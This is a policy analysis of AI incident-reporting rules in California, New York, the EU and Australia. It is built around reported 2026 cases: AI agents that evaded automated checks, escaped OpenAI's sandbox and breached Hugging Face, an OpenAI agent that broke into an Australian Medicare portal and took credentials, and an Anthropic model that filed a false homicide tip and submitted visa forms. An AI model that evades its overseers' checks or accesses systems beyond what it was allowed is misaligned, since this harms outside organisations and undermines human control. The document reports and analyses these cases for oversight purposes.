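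The first requirement is that the agents used deception against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena, writing soon after the breach, thought one could argue that they did, but noted that the agents might just have tried everything that could solve their task. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents evaded automated checks, which makes deception more plausible, though a lawyer could still argue that evading a check is different from deceiving the company that runs it.

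The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That probably reads the exception too broadly. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that the company had considered that the models might attack a real company. If every evaluation qualified for the exception, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything its models did before release.

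The hardest condition to meet is that the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk, and that a breach with limited financial harm is far less serious than mass injury. But the breach involved two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, an autonomous cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control. The harm was smaller than the definition describes, but the clause requires increased risk, not actual harm. This is a reasonable argument for reporting, though a company that wanted to keep quiet could make an equally reasonable argument against it.

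The state took the narrower view and said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, and those did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

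Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to the fourth category. A company must work out whether its model was deceptive and how much the danger has grown before it can tell whether it has to report. But a government would want the report because it doesn't yet know these things. A nuclear crew can declare an emergency on an instrument reading alone, but SB 53 has no equivalent trigger.

OpenAI's procedure may add to the delay. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff assess, investigate and remedy a possible incident, and as part of that response they analyse whether the law requires a report. If they leave the legal analysis until after the investigation, OpenAI may not recognise that an incident is reportable until the emergency is over.

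### The 24-hour duty

California's duty to report imminent danger within 24 hours, instead of 15 days, applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories of incident require that someone has already suffered harm. If a developer discovered that its model was about to disable a hospital's equipment, the 24-hour duty would not apply until the model had injured somebody, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

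The duty would not have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, even if it had been in force in June 2025, because a user describing gun violence to a chatbot does not fit any of the four categories.

The recipient is also uncertain, because a developer must choose an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which could be a police force, a fire service or a public health department. That flexibility is useful if the developer has already worked out whom to call. Some may not have, since two days after the attack OpenAI had to ask British Columbia's government how to reach the RCMP.

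### Deadlines counted from June and from July

If all these rules had been in force in the summer of 2026 and had clearly covered any model that escapes its developer's controls, whether or not it harms anyone, OpenAI's deadline would have depended on when it "discovered" the incident. On 27 June, its security staff traced an alert to agents moving through the company's network. It connected the agents with Hugging Face on 20 July.

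| Limit | Deadline if the clock started on 27 June | Deadline if the clock started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California) | 12 July | 4 August |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 2 July | 25 July |
| 72 hours (New York) | 30 June | 23 July |
| 48 hours (proposed for California) | 29 June | 22 July |

All four limits hardly matter if they run from 20 July, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July. If they run from 27 June, New York's would have required notification at least 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face, while California's would have expired the day after they entered.

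An early notification might have achieved nothing if the recipient had not followed up. But an official who asked whether the test was still running would have learned that it was, and might have asked why it was continuing.

A shorter deadline therefore helps only if companies must report an escape inside their own network. The European code's deadline would have been hard to trigger in June, because it runs from when a company learns that a model was involved in a serious incident, and the agents had not yet attacked anyone outside OpenAI.

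### The gap for unreleased models

California's duty to report incidents already covers models that the public cannot use. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use. The obstacle to applying the duty to the Hugging Face breach was the amount of harm, not that OpenAI was still testing.

In Europe, by contrast, the code's category of "serious cybersecurity breach" fits the events of July quite well, but the Act may not have applied to one of the models involved. Kodama and Chen note that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 55 does not cover a model outside that definition, and the code only explains how to comply with duties that the Act imposes.

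There are two good arguments against so wide a gap. First, the exclusion should not protect a model that is already on the European market merely because its developer is also testing it. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model, and CBS News describes only the more capable one as unreleased. Second, a company should not be able to escape the duty by removing a model's safeguards, though OpenAI might answer that it was testing a version without the usual safety filters.

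The other argument is about when a model begins to exist in law. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and count the provider's later development as part of the same model. The Act's duties might therefore apply to a model before its release, at least if the provider intends to sell it. The argument is weaker for an internal prototype that nobody plans to release, and the wording of the exclusion still favours the developer.

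The Act's definition of a serious incident is also narrower than the code's list. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, according to Xinhua. If these contained personal data, the breach might have involved fundamental rights. Otherwise, OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not a serious incident under the Act.

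The Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July whatever the answer, because its enforcement powers over these models began only in August.

The gap will matter more if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. Arnold and Llerena argue that a company is usually the first and most sophisticated user of its own models, that the models it uses internally are often more capable than anything it sells, and that it may run them with fewer safeguards to see what they can do. All of this was true of the July test. A reporting duty that starts at release would not cover a period when the danger to outsiders can be greater than it is after release.

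SB 53 partly addresses this with a second channel. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal weak monitoring before an accident, but they are too infrequent to serve as a warning. If a developer had sent one on 26 June, the alert of 27 June would have had to wait for the next summary in the autumn.

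The law also requires Cal OES to restrict these summaries to staff with a need to know, and does not list them among the documents Cal OES may share with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions hard to understand, since information about unreleased models is probably what national security officials would most want to see.

### What cyber rules ask of the victim

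Hugging Face could have had duties of its own under the rules on cyberattacks. These rules generally require the attacked organisation to report the attack, whoever or whatever carried it out.

In the United States, the main reporting duty will come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The rule implementing it was not final in November 2026, so the duty did not bind Hugging Face in July. The 2024 draft would cover companies in critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, if they exceed the government's size limits for small businesses or meet other criteria for their sector. The final wording will determine whether Hugging Face is covered.

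If CIRCIA had applied, Hugging Face would have had to report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a serious incident had occurred. It had stopped the intrusion by 13 July and announced on 16 July that it had told law enforcement, so it acted at about the speed the Act would require. But telling the FBI does not by itself meet the duty to report to CISA. If a company does not report, CISA can demand information and then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can enforce in court.

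The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires faster reporting, in stages. A company must send its national cybersecurity response team or another designated authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning need only state whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident might affect other countries, which a company can usually judge on the first day.

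NIS2 covers medium-sized and larger cloud computing providers, among others. It may cover Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models and has an office in Paris, but that depends on where the company has its main establishment and how the relevant country has written the directive into law. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Maximum fines for the most important companies must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

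| | CIRCIA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in July 2026 | Rule not final | In force through national laws |
| First message | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 24 hours from awareness |
| Deadline if Hugging Face knew on 13 July | 16 July | 14 July |
| Later messages | Supplements as facts emerge | Notification at 72 hours and a final report within a month of it |

A victim can usually report sooner than the developer, because it can see the break-in even if it does not know who is responsible. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence, so an authority that received early notices from both might have connected the two before either company did.

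OpenAI might itself count as a victim under these rules, because its agents took control of one of its research clusters on 19 July. But legislators wrote the rules with outside attackers in mind, and a company could plausibly argue that software it was running on purpose had not gained unauthorised access. An AI incident law should settle whether such access counts as unauthorised.

### What happens to a report in California

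A company that decides to report in California uses a secure web portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* places under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Members of the public can use it too. SB 53 requires the form to include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
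- whether it involved internal use of a model

A developer could complete this form in a few minutes, which helps in an emergency. But the law does not require the form to cover whether the danger is continuing, what the company has done to stop it, which other organisations the model has affected or whom to telephone. After the Bayer explosion, Metro 9-1-1 in West Virginia put a callback number among its first five questions for chemical plants. California would do well to follow that example, especially for reports due within 24 hours.

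Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. SB 53 sets no time limit for the review and gives the office no power to demand more information, inspect a company or order it to stop running a model. The office or the attorney general may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the consequences of a report are unclear.

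The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request, and even legislators may receive redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025). The legislature argued that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, which is a good reason for secrecy during an emergency but a weaker one a year later.

The public cannot tell how much developers have used the portal. Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents, starting on 1 January 2027. Its web page *Reports to the Legislature* lists no such count for 2026. Anonymity may be hard to preserve, because so few companies train models of this size that a reader could often guess which one reported an unusual incident.

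California is still working out what to do with the incident information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort it among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. One of the report's contributors has since joined Cal OES, so the office is at least gaining some specialist knowledge.

### OpenAI's request and the state's response

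On 3 August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

This was only partly a reversal, though news reports described it as one. OpenAI had strongly opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web. But OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 was less direct than some headlines suggested. Its August 2025 letter to Newsom asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones without mentioning SB 53 by name, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*.

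OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger protection against models getting around a developer's internal security.

This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, in which agents copied private code. It would probably not cover the German-language wiki, because posting on a dormant website doesn't necessarily expose anything confidential. It is less clear whether the definition covers the alert of 27 June, when the agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. It might, because it includes the word "could", and agents able to break one company's controls could presumably break another's.

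OpenAI's wording also concerns monitoring and does not specify whom a developer must notify or how soon. Without a duty to report, a government would still depend on the company to volunteer what its monitors found.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode welcomed the request but called OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". In a post that The Next Web quoted, he wrote that many policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before release. OpenAI has more influence than most in persuading them.

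The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, which ended without a change to SB 53's reporting rules. On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of AI development, with independent verification. They said they expected the technology to move faster than governments.

Two weeks later, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including an expansion of reportable incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, released on 18 November, would widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety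 framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The recommendations would also cut the 15-day reporting limit to 48 hours, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to carry them out.

The 48-hour reporting limit could make the shutdown power hard to use. The state would use the power when a company refused to contain a model itself, but it would first have to know about the incident. Under that limit, a developer could lawfully stay silent throughout an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face. California would need a separate duty to report much sooner when a model is still out of control.

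### The case against wider duties

A wider reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so its record will look worse. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar effect with risk assessments. A company that must report what an assessment finds, but can decide how thorough the assessment is, has a reason to make it superficial. They recommend setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

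Bonta's lawsuit makes this worry more serious. According to KPBS, the complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Other developers may therefore decide to disclose less. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but, unlike CIRCIA, does not stop anyone from using them as evidence against the company that filed them. The legislature could add similar protection, limited to the report itself, when it widens the reporting duty.

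Companies also object to duplication. One escape could soon require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU under different definitions, while Congress considers federal bills and Australia plans its own law. OpenAI warned about such fragmentation in its 2025 letter to Newsom. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by allowing Cal OES to accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own. Congress has not yet passed such a rule, so Cal OES cannot use this provision yet.

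Reporting can also distract the people trying to contain an incident. A short first notice, which Arnold and Llerena also favour, deals with most of this problem. They add that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may allow relaxed deadlines. A relaxed deadline suits the full explanation, which OpenAI did not publish until 26 August, but the first notice has to come sooner, because a warning could have prevented harm only in the two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the intrusion.

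The volume of reports need not overwhelm officials. If five developers each had 80 incidents a year like those OpenAI admitted to Bonta's investigators, and each report took an official four hours to assess, the reports would take 1,600 hours a year, slightly less than one full-time job. The workload would rise steeply if companies had to report every time a model cheated on a test or ignored an instruction. Legislators could limit it by requiring prompt notification only when a model has escaped its developer's controls or reached someone else's systems, and leaving lesser misbehaviour to the quarterly summaries.

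## OpenAI's late warning to Australia

The AI incident laws of California, New York and the European Union direct companies to report to officials in those places. Australia had no such law in June 2026, when an experimental OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when to tell the Australians, whom to write to and what to say.

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by the agency Services Australia, where researchers look up aggregate figures from Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing a model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's own account, the model was trying to find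 out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in communities across the state of Victoria. It struggled to find the figures and discovered a way into the non-public part of the service.

The damage was small. The portal held no individual medical records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the network. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The case is also unusually well documented. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, has published a timeline based on them.

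### From the break-in to the prime minister's office

All times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Clock time | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4:00–5:00 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 days |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 35½ hours |
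| 15 September, 5:26 p.m. | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber intelligence agency, learns of the breach | 4 days 3 hours |
| 15 September, 6:00 p.m. | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 34 minutes |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 4 days |

The portal stayed online for about 88½ days after the break-in. OpenAI accounted for 83 days of that delay (94%) and Services Australia for the other five and a half.

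Some reports give 84 days instead of 83 for the time between the break-in and OpenAI's email. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June to 10 September. The agent entered the portal before dawn on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI sent the email from San Francisco on the morning of 9 September, when it was already 10 September in Australia. The 84-day count combines the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email. Using either country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

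Nobody noticed the break-in for most of the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face breach in July had prompted a review of billions of earlier training and test runs. The Australian government's systems had not detected it either. A reporting deadline could not have led to earlier discovery, since it would have started only when OpenAI knew about the break-in. Better monitoring might have revealed it sooner, and OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and paged staff for an urgent review.

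The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During that time it knew of a way into a government server that the government did not know about. The agent had apparently kept no access, but someone else could still have found the flaw. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that the typical time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

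OpenAI also missed an easy opportunity to tell the government when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles on 1 September. Altman did not mention OpenAI's breach of Australia's systems, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian's Australian edition. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach at least 20 days earlier. Altman should have told Marles if he knew about it, and if he didn't know, OpenAI had failed to brief him before the meeting.

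### The tip-off inbox

OpenAI sent its notification to an email address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. Gallagher said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The email arrived in the middle of the night on a Thursday, and staff found it 35 hours later, on Friday afternoon. If they checked the inbox at about the same time each day, they should have found the email within about 24 hours, so they may have missed it when they checked on Thursday.

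The address was a reasonable place to report a flaw. Independent researchers, who often have no other contact, use such inboxes to reach the technical staff who can repair a system. But OpenAI had a team in Australia, which ASD reached on 16 September, and Altman had recently become acquainted with Marles. A telephone call to the agency or ASD could have alerted someone to look for the email.

The wording of the email probably also slowed the response. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", a term for a weakness that somebody might exploit, although its own agent had already exploited this one. OpenAI explained further down that the model had read parts of internal files and written a small test file to the server, so a careful reader could tell that an intrusion had occurred. But Services Australia handled the message much as it might have handled any tip about a weakness,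 by first checking whether the weakness was real.

That check did not begin until Monday 14 September. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, told other technology executives that day about "a potential vulnerability". Analysts at Services Australia's round-the-clock cybersecurity operations centre continued the investigation overnight. On Tuesday, specialists who test systems by trying to break into them helped confirm the flaw.

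Given the hoaxes, it was sensible for the agency to check whether the email was genuine, but it could have done so by phoning OpenAI on Friday. OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence. If OpenAI had confirmed the message, Services Australia could have taken the portal offline before the weekend and tested the flaw afterwards. Researchers would have lost access to some statistics for a few days, which would have done little harm.

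### A "low" rating and routine briefings

Services Australia confirmed the flaw and escalated the incident, but rated its impact as "low". Officials then passed the news through the government at an ordinary pace.

| Date | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
| 14–15 September | Other executives at the agency |
| 15 September | ASD |
| 17 September | Gallagher's senior advisers |
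| 19 September | The offices of Albanese, Marles and four other ministers; the AI Safety Institute; the National Office of Cyber Security; the National Cyber Security Coordinator |
| 24 September | The public |

On 16 September officials decided that McDonald would tell Gallagher's office the next day at a "regular catchup". After her advisers heard about the matter, Gallagher asked for an urgent formal meeting, which took place on 18 September. Meanwhile, ASD helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for five days later.

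The rating was defensible as a measure of what the agent had taken, since the portal held no patient records, but it was a poor guide to who needed to know. An American company had lost control of an AI system that had broken into a foreign government's server. The same agent, or others like it, might also have accessed other agencies' systems. The National Cyber Security Coordinator was well placed to ask those agencies whether this had happened, but she did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

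At 4:24 p.m. on Saturday 19 September, someone in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether his agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier in 2026. He replied that it had not, because staff had been concentrating on verifying and fixing the flaw and looking for other signs of intrusion. Gallagher's representative suggested advising the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

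McDonald's priorities were reasonable for a cybersecurity team with a vulnerability to fix. The institute probably couldn't have fixed it any faster, but it might have known what to ask OpenAI about the model, such as whether similar versions were still running and what other tasks they had been given. Those questions could wait in a slower intrusion by a human hacker, but here the answers might have shown sooner whether any danger continued.

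Officials also worried about publicity. On 18 September, one of Gallagher's staff sent McDonald news of the publication targets in OpenAI's new reporting framework and asked whether the company was going to announce the Medicare breach. McDonald said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to disclose anything about the breach unless both sides consented. The portal had been offline since Tuesday, so there was less need for secrecy to protect it during repairs. The agreement would also have let the government delay OpenAI's public disclosure for its own convenience. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly.

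### What the first email got wrong

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials (passwords, keys and similar secrets that give access to a system). On 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the intrusions and its response to them. The statement's findings, as reproduced by IT-Online, include the retrieval of "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics".

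An agency that believes nobody has taken its credentials has less reason to replace them, and an intruder who has valid credentials may be able to get back in after the original flaw is fixed. Taking the portal offline reduced that danger, but it would not have protected any other system that accepted the same credentials.

The mistaken reassurance also spread inside the government. In the briefing sent to Gallagher on 18 September, officials wrote that there was no evidence of access to credentials. They were still checking their logs to make sure the agent had done no more than OpenAI's notification described. They were right to check, but the notification was incomplete. OpenAI may have corrected the error privately before 28 September, since it had several discussions with Services Australia on 19 September.

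The error undermines OpenAI's reason for waiting. OpenAI had spent at least 29 days validating the facts, and its email still gave the wrong impression about one of the details a victim most needs. A notice on 12 August saying only that an agent had entered the server, and that OpenAI did not yet know what the agent had taken, would have been more useful and less misleading.

The first official account of the agents' other visits was also too reassuring. Marles said on 24 September that the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's statement four days later described a more complicated situation.

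| Body | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | A public mapping tool returned configuration details, operational logs and website data |
| Victorian Department of Health | Agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Agents downloaded apparently public statistics and failed in separate attempts to bypass access controls |

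OpenAI found no access to individuals' records at any of these bodies. It said it was unclear how much of the Victorian material should have been accessible, which depends on the department's policies. Still, ordinary visitors don't try to get past access controls, even unsuccessfully. By the time of a parliamentary hearing in October, Information Age was reporting that the agents had accessed data from at least five federal and state websites.

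### OpenAI's explanation to parliament

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to attend. "I want to begin with an apology," Kwon told the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations concerned. He conceded that it should have told them much sooner, and said it had learned to inform people "even with partial information". He also accepted that notices needed to go through the right channels to reach all the relevant parts of a government. He agreed with a committee member's suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

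OpenAI deserves some credit for giving the warning, since it had no clear duty to report in Australia and could probably have kept quiet. But the delay was more serious because Services Australia had no other source of warning.

OpenAI's delay and the government's were both worth fixing, but OpenAI's was much longer. If OpenAI had followed Kwon's advice on 12 August and Services Australia had responded as quickly as it later did, the portal would have gone offline on about 17 August, 29 days earlier. If OpenAI had still waited until September but the government had acted the moment the email arrived, the portal would have gone offline about five and a half days earlier.

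The committee also asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write the email. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. According to Antena 3, Guardian Australia later reported that the company's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final version before sending it. The use of AI attracted ridicule, but it is minor compared with the choice of recipient. A short, accurate message drafted by AI in August would have helped Services Australia more than one written by a person in September.

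OpenAI told the committee that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its misaligned agents. Its review goes back to November 2025 and covers about 50 petabytes of data. The company is using around 7,000 specialised processors for the review, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Kwon said OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public.

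He promised immediate notification and regular updates in future. OpenAI has also cut off live internet access in the research environments involved, so models there see only stored copies of web pages. In its September statement, the company said it had paused training and testing that involved tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. These measures make a repeat less likely. The promise of immediate notification is harder to assess because the company has not specified a time limit in hours.

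### What Australia has accepted and what it has enacted

Albanese set up a taskforce, led by his department, to run an urgent review with help from ASD, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and other bodies. On 10 November he announced that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations.

The review recommended that the government *consider* mandatory reporting within set times, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, an Albanian report based on Reuters, adds that turning the recommendations into legal duties is a later step, and that some need further study first. Several news reports made mandatory reporting sound closer than it was. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government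 website* said that Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. The headline of HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* treated the review itself as imposing the duty, which a review cannot do.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news compilation edited partly by AI, has the fullest account of the package. The following summary of the measures that relate to notification draws on it and the other reports.

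| Measure | Status after the November announcement |
|---|---|
| A duty on AI companies to report incidents within a set time | Accepted as a recommendation to consider; no time limit announced and no law passed |
| A prescribed way of notifying the government | Promised in national AI standards due by the end of 2026; not enacted |
| Some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly | Expected as part of the scheme; not enacted |
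| Clearer rules on when agencies must report and escalate cyber incidents | Accepted |
| A criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | Accepted as an option for two departments and the federal police to study |

Albanese had planned the national standards before he knew about the break-in. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reported that he intended to legislate them early in 2027. The review has added incident reporting to that planned law, which may be quicker than passing a separate bill. The criminal offence is likely to take longer.

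OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment for the June break-in. The later details in HeadTopics' account of the November package do not establish its opening claim that the agent broke no current law. The federal police told parliament only that they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Marles had said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law.

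As Albanese described it, the proposed reporting duty would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. This is much wider than California's definition, which mostly requires that somebody has been hurt, and it would almost certainly have covered the Medicare portal incident. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the parliamentary committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would already notify the Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it found such an incident.

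How much the duty achieves will depend on the time limit and when it starts. A 72-hour limit running from OpenAI's own record of the breach would have required it to tell Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did. A 15-day limit like California's would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 27 August. If the limit started only when a company had finished validating the facts, OpenAI could argue that it had complied by writing in September.

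The recommendation on agencies' own procedures has attracted less attention than the one on companies, but the government can probably carry it out sooner, because telling departments whom to call does not usually require an act of parliament. It addresses delays like the four days Services Australia took to inform ASD after finding the email. Agencies will also have to decide who receives urgent AI notifications outside office hours, because a company could otherwise meet a strict deadline with an email sent at 2:42 a.m. that nobody opens until the following afternoon.

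## AI companies and the US government in late 2026

On 7 October 2026, the day after Kwon apologised in Sydney for OpenAI's late warning, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that one of its models had sent them a false tip about a murder nearly 12 weeks earlier. Anthropic had known about the tip for nine days. On 8 October, it told the US State Department that another model had been submitting visa applications. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, and this time they had told the government before making the announcement.

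### The visa forms and the false tip

The visa applications came from an unreleased research model. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic had given the model a practice copy of a government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a department official who said that one application arrived in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

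The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic had told the model not to log in or share personal information, but had not told it to avoid forms.

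| | False tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts | 18 July | May and August |
| Anthropic finds out | 28 September | Late September |
| Anthropic tells the body concerned | 7 October | 8 October |
| Anthropic briefs the White House task force on AI | 9 October | 9 October |

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. News reports about the federal notice mention both dates.

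The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The delay was 81 days, and Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a review Anthropic had done before then, which found models that had reached the open internet. The May visa application predated that review, which either did not cover it or missed it. A search for hacking could easily miss a form submission, because it looks much like ordinary web use.

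The remaining nine days compare well with the 29 that OpenAI took in the Medicare portal case, and they roughly fit what Anthropic told the Australian parliamentary committee it would do. They still seem too long, because Anthropic had a transcript with the text of the tip and the name of the website, and the police mainly needed to know that the tip was false. A false witness statement can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and only a spam filter kept this one from reaching the police.

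Anthropic's report covered several other cases. In one, a model found a flaw in a university's server and ran commands on it. In another, a model took working access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally costs money. Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved and that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, at the request of some of them, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

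### "Not optional"

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and his vice-chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Anthropic contacted the Force's leaders on 9 October, and hours later they issued a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". They called disclosure "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

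Set beside the rule for nuclear plants, the statement has little in it that a duty officer could follow.

| | Super Intelligence Force's statement | NRC rule for nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A voluntary agreement with AI companies | Federal regulation |
| Recipient | Not named, apart from "the entities involved and the public" in Anthropic's case | State and local agencies, then the NRC's operations centre |
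| Trigger | "Incidents", undefined | Four emergency classes and a list of other events |
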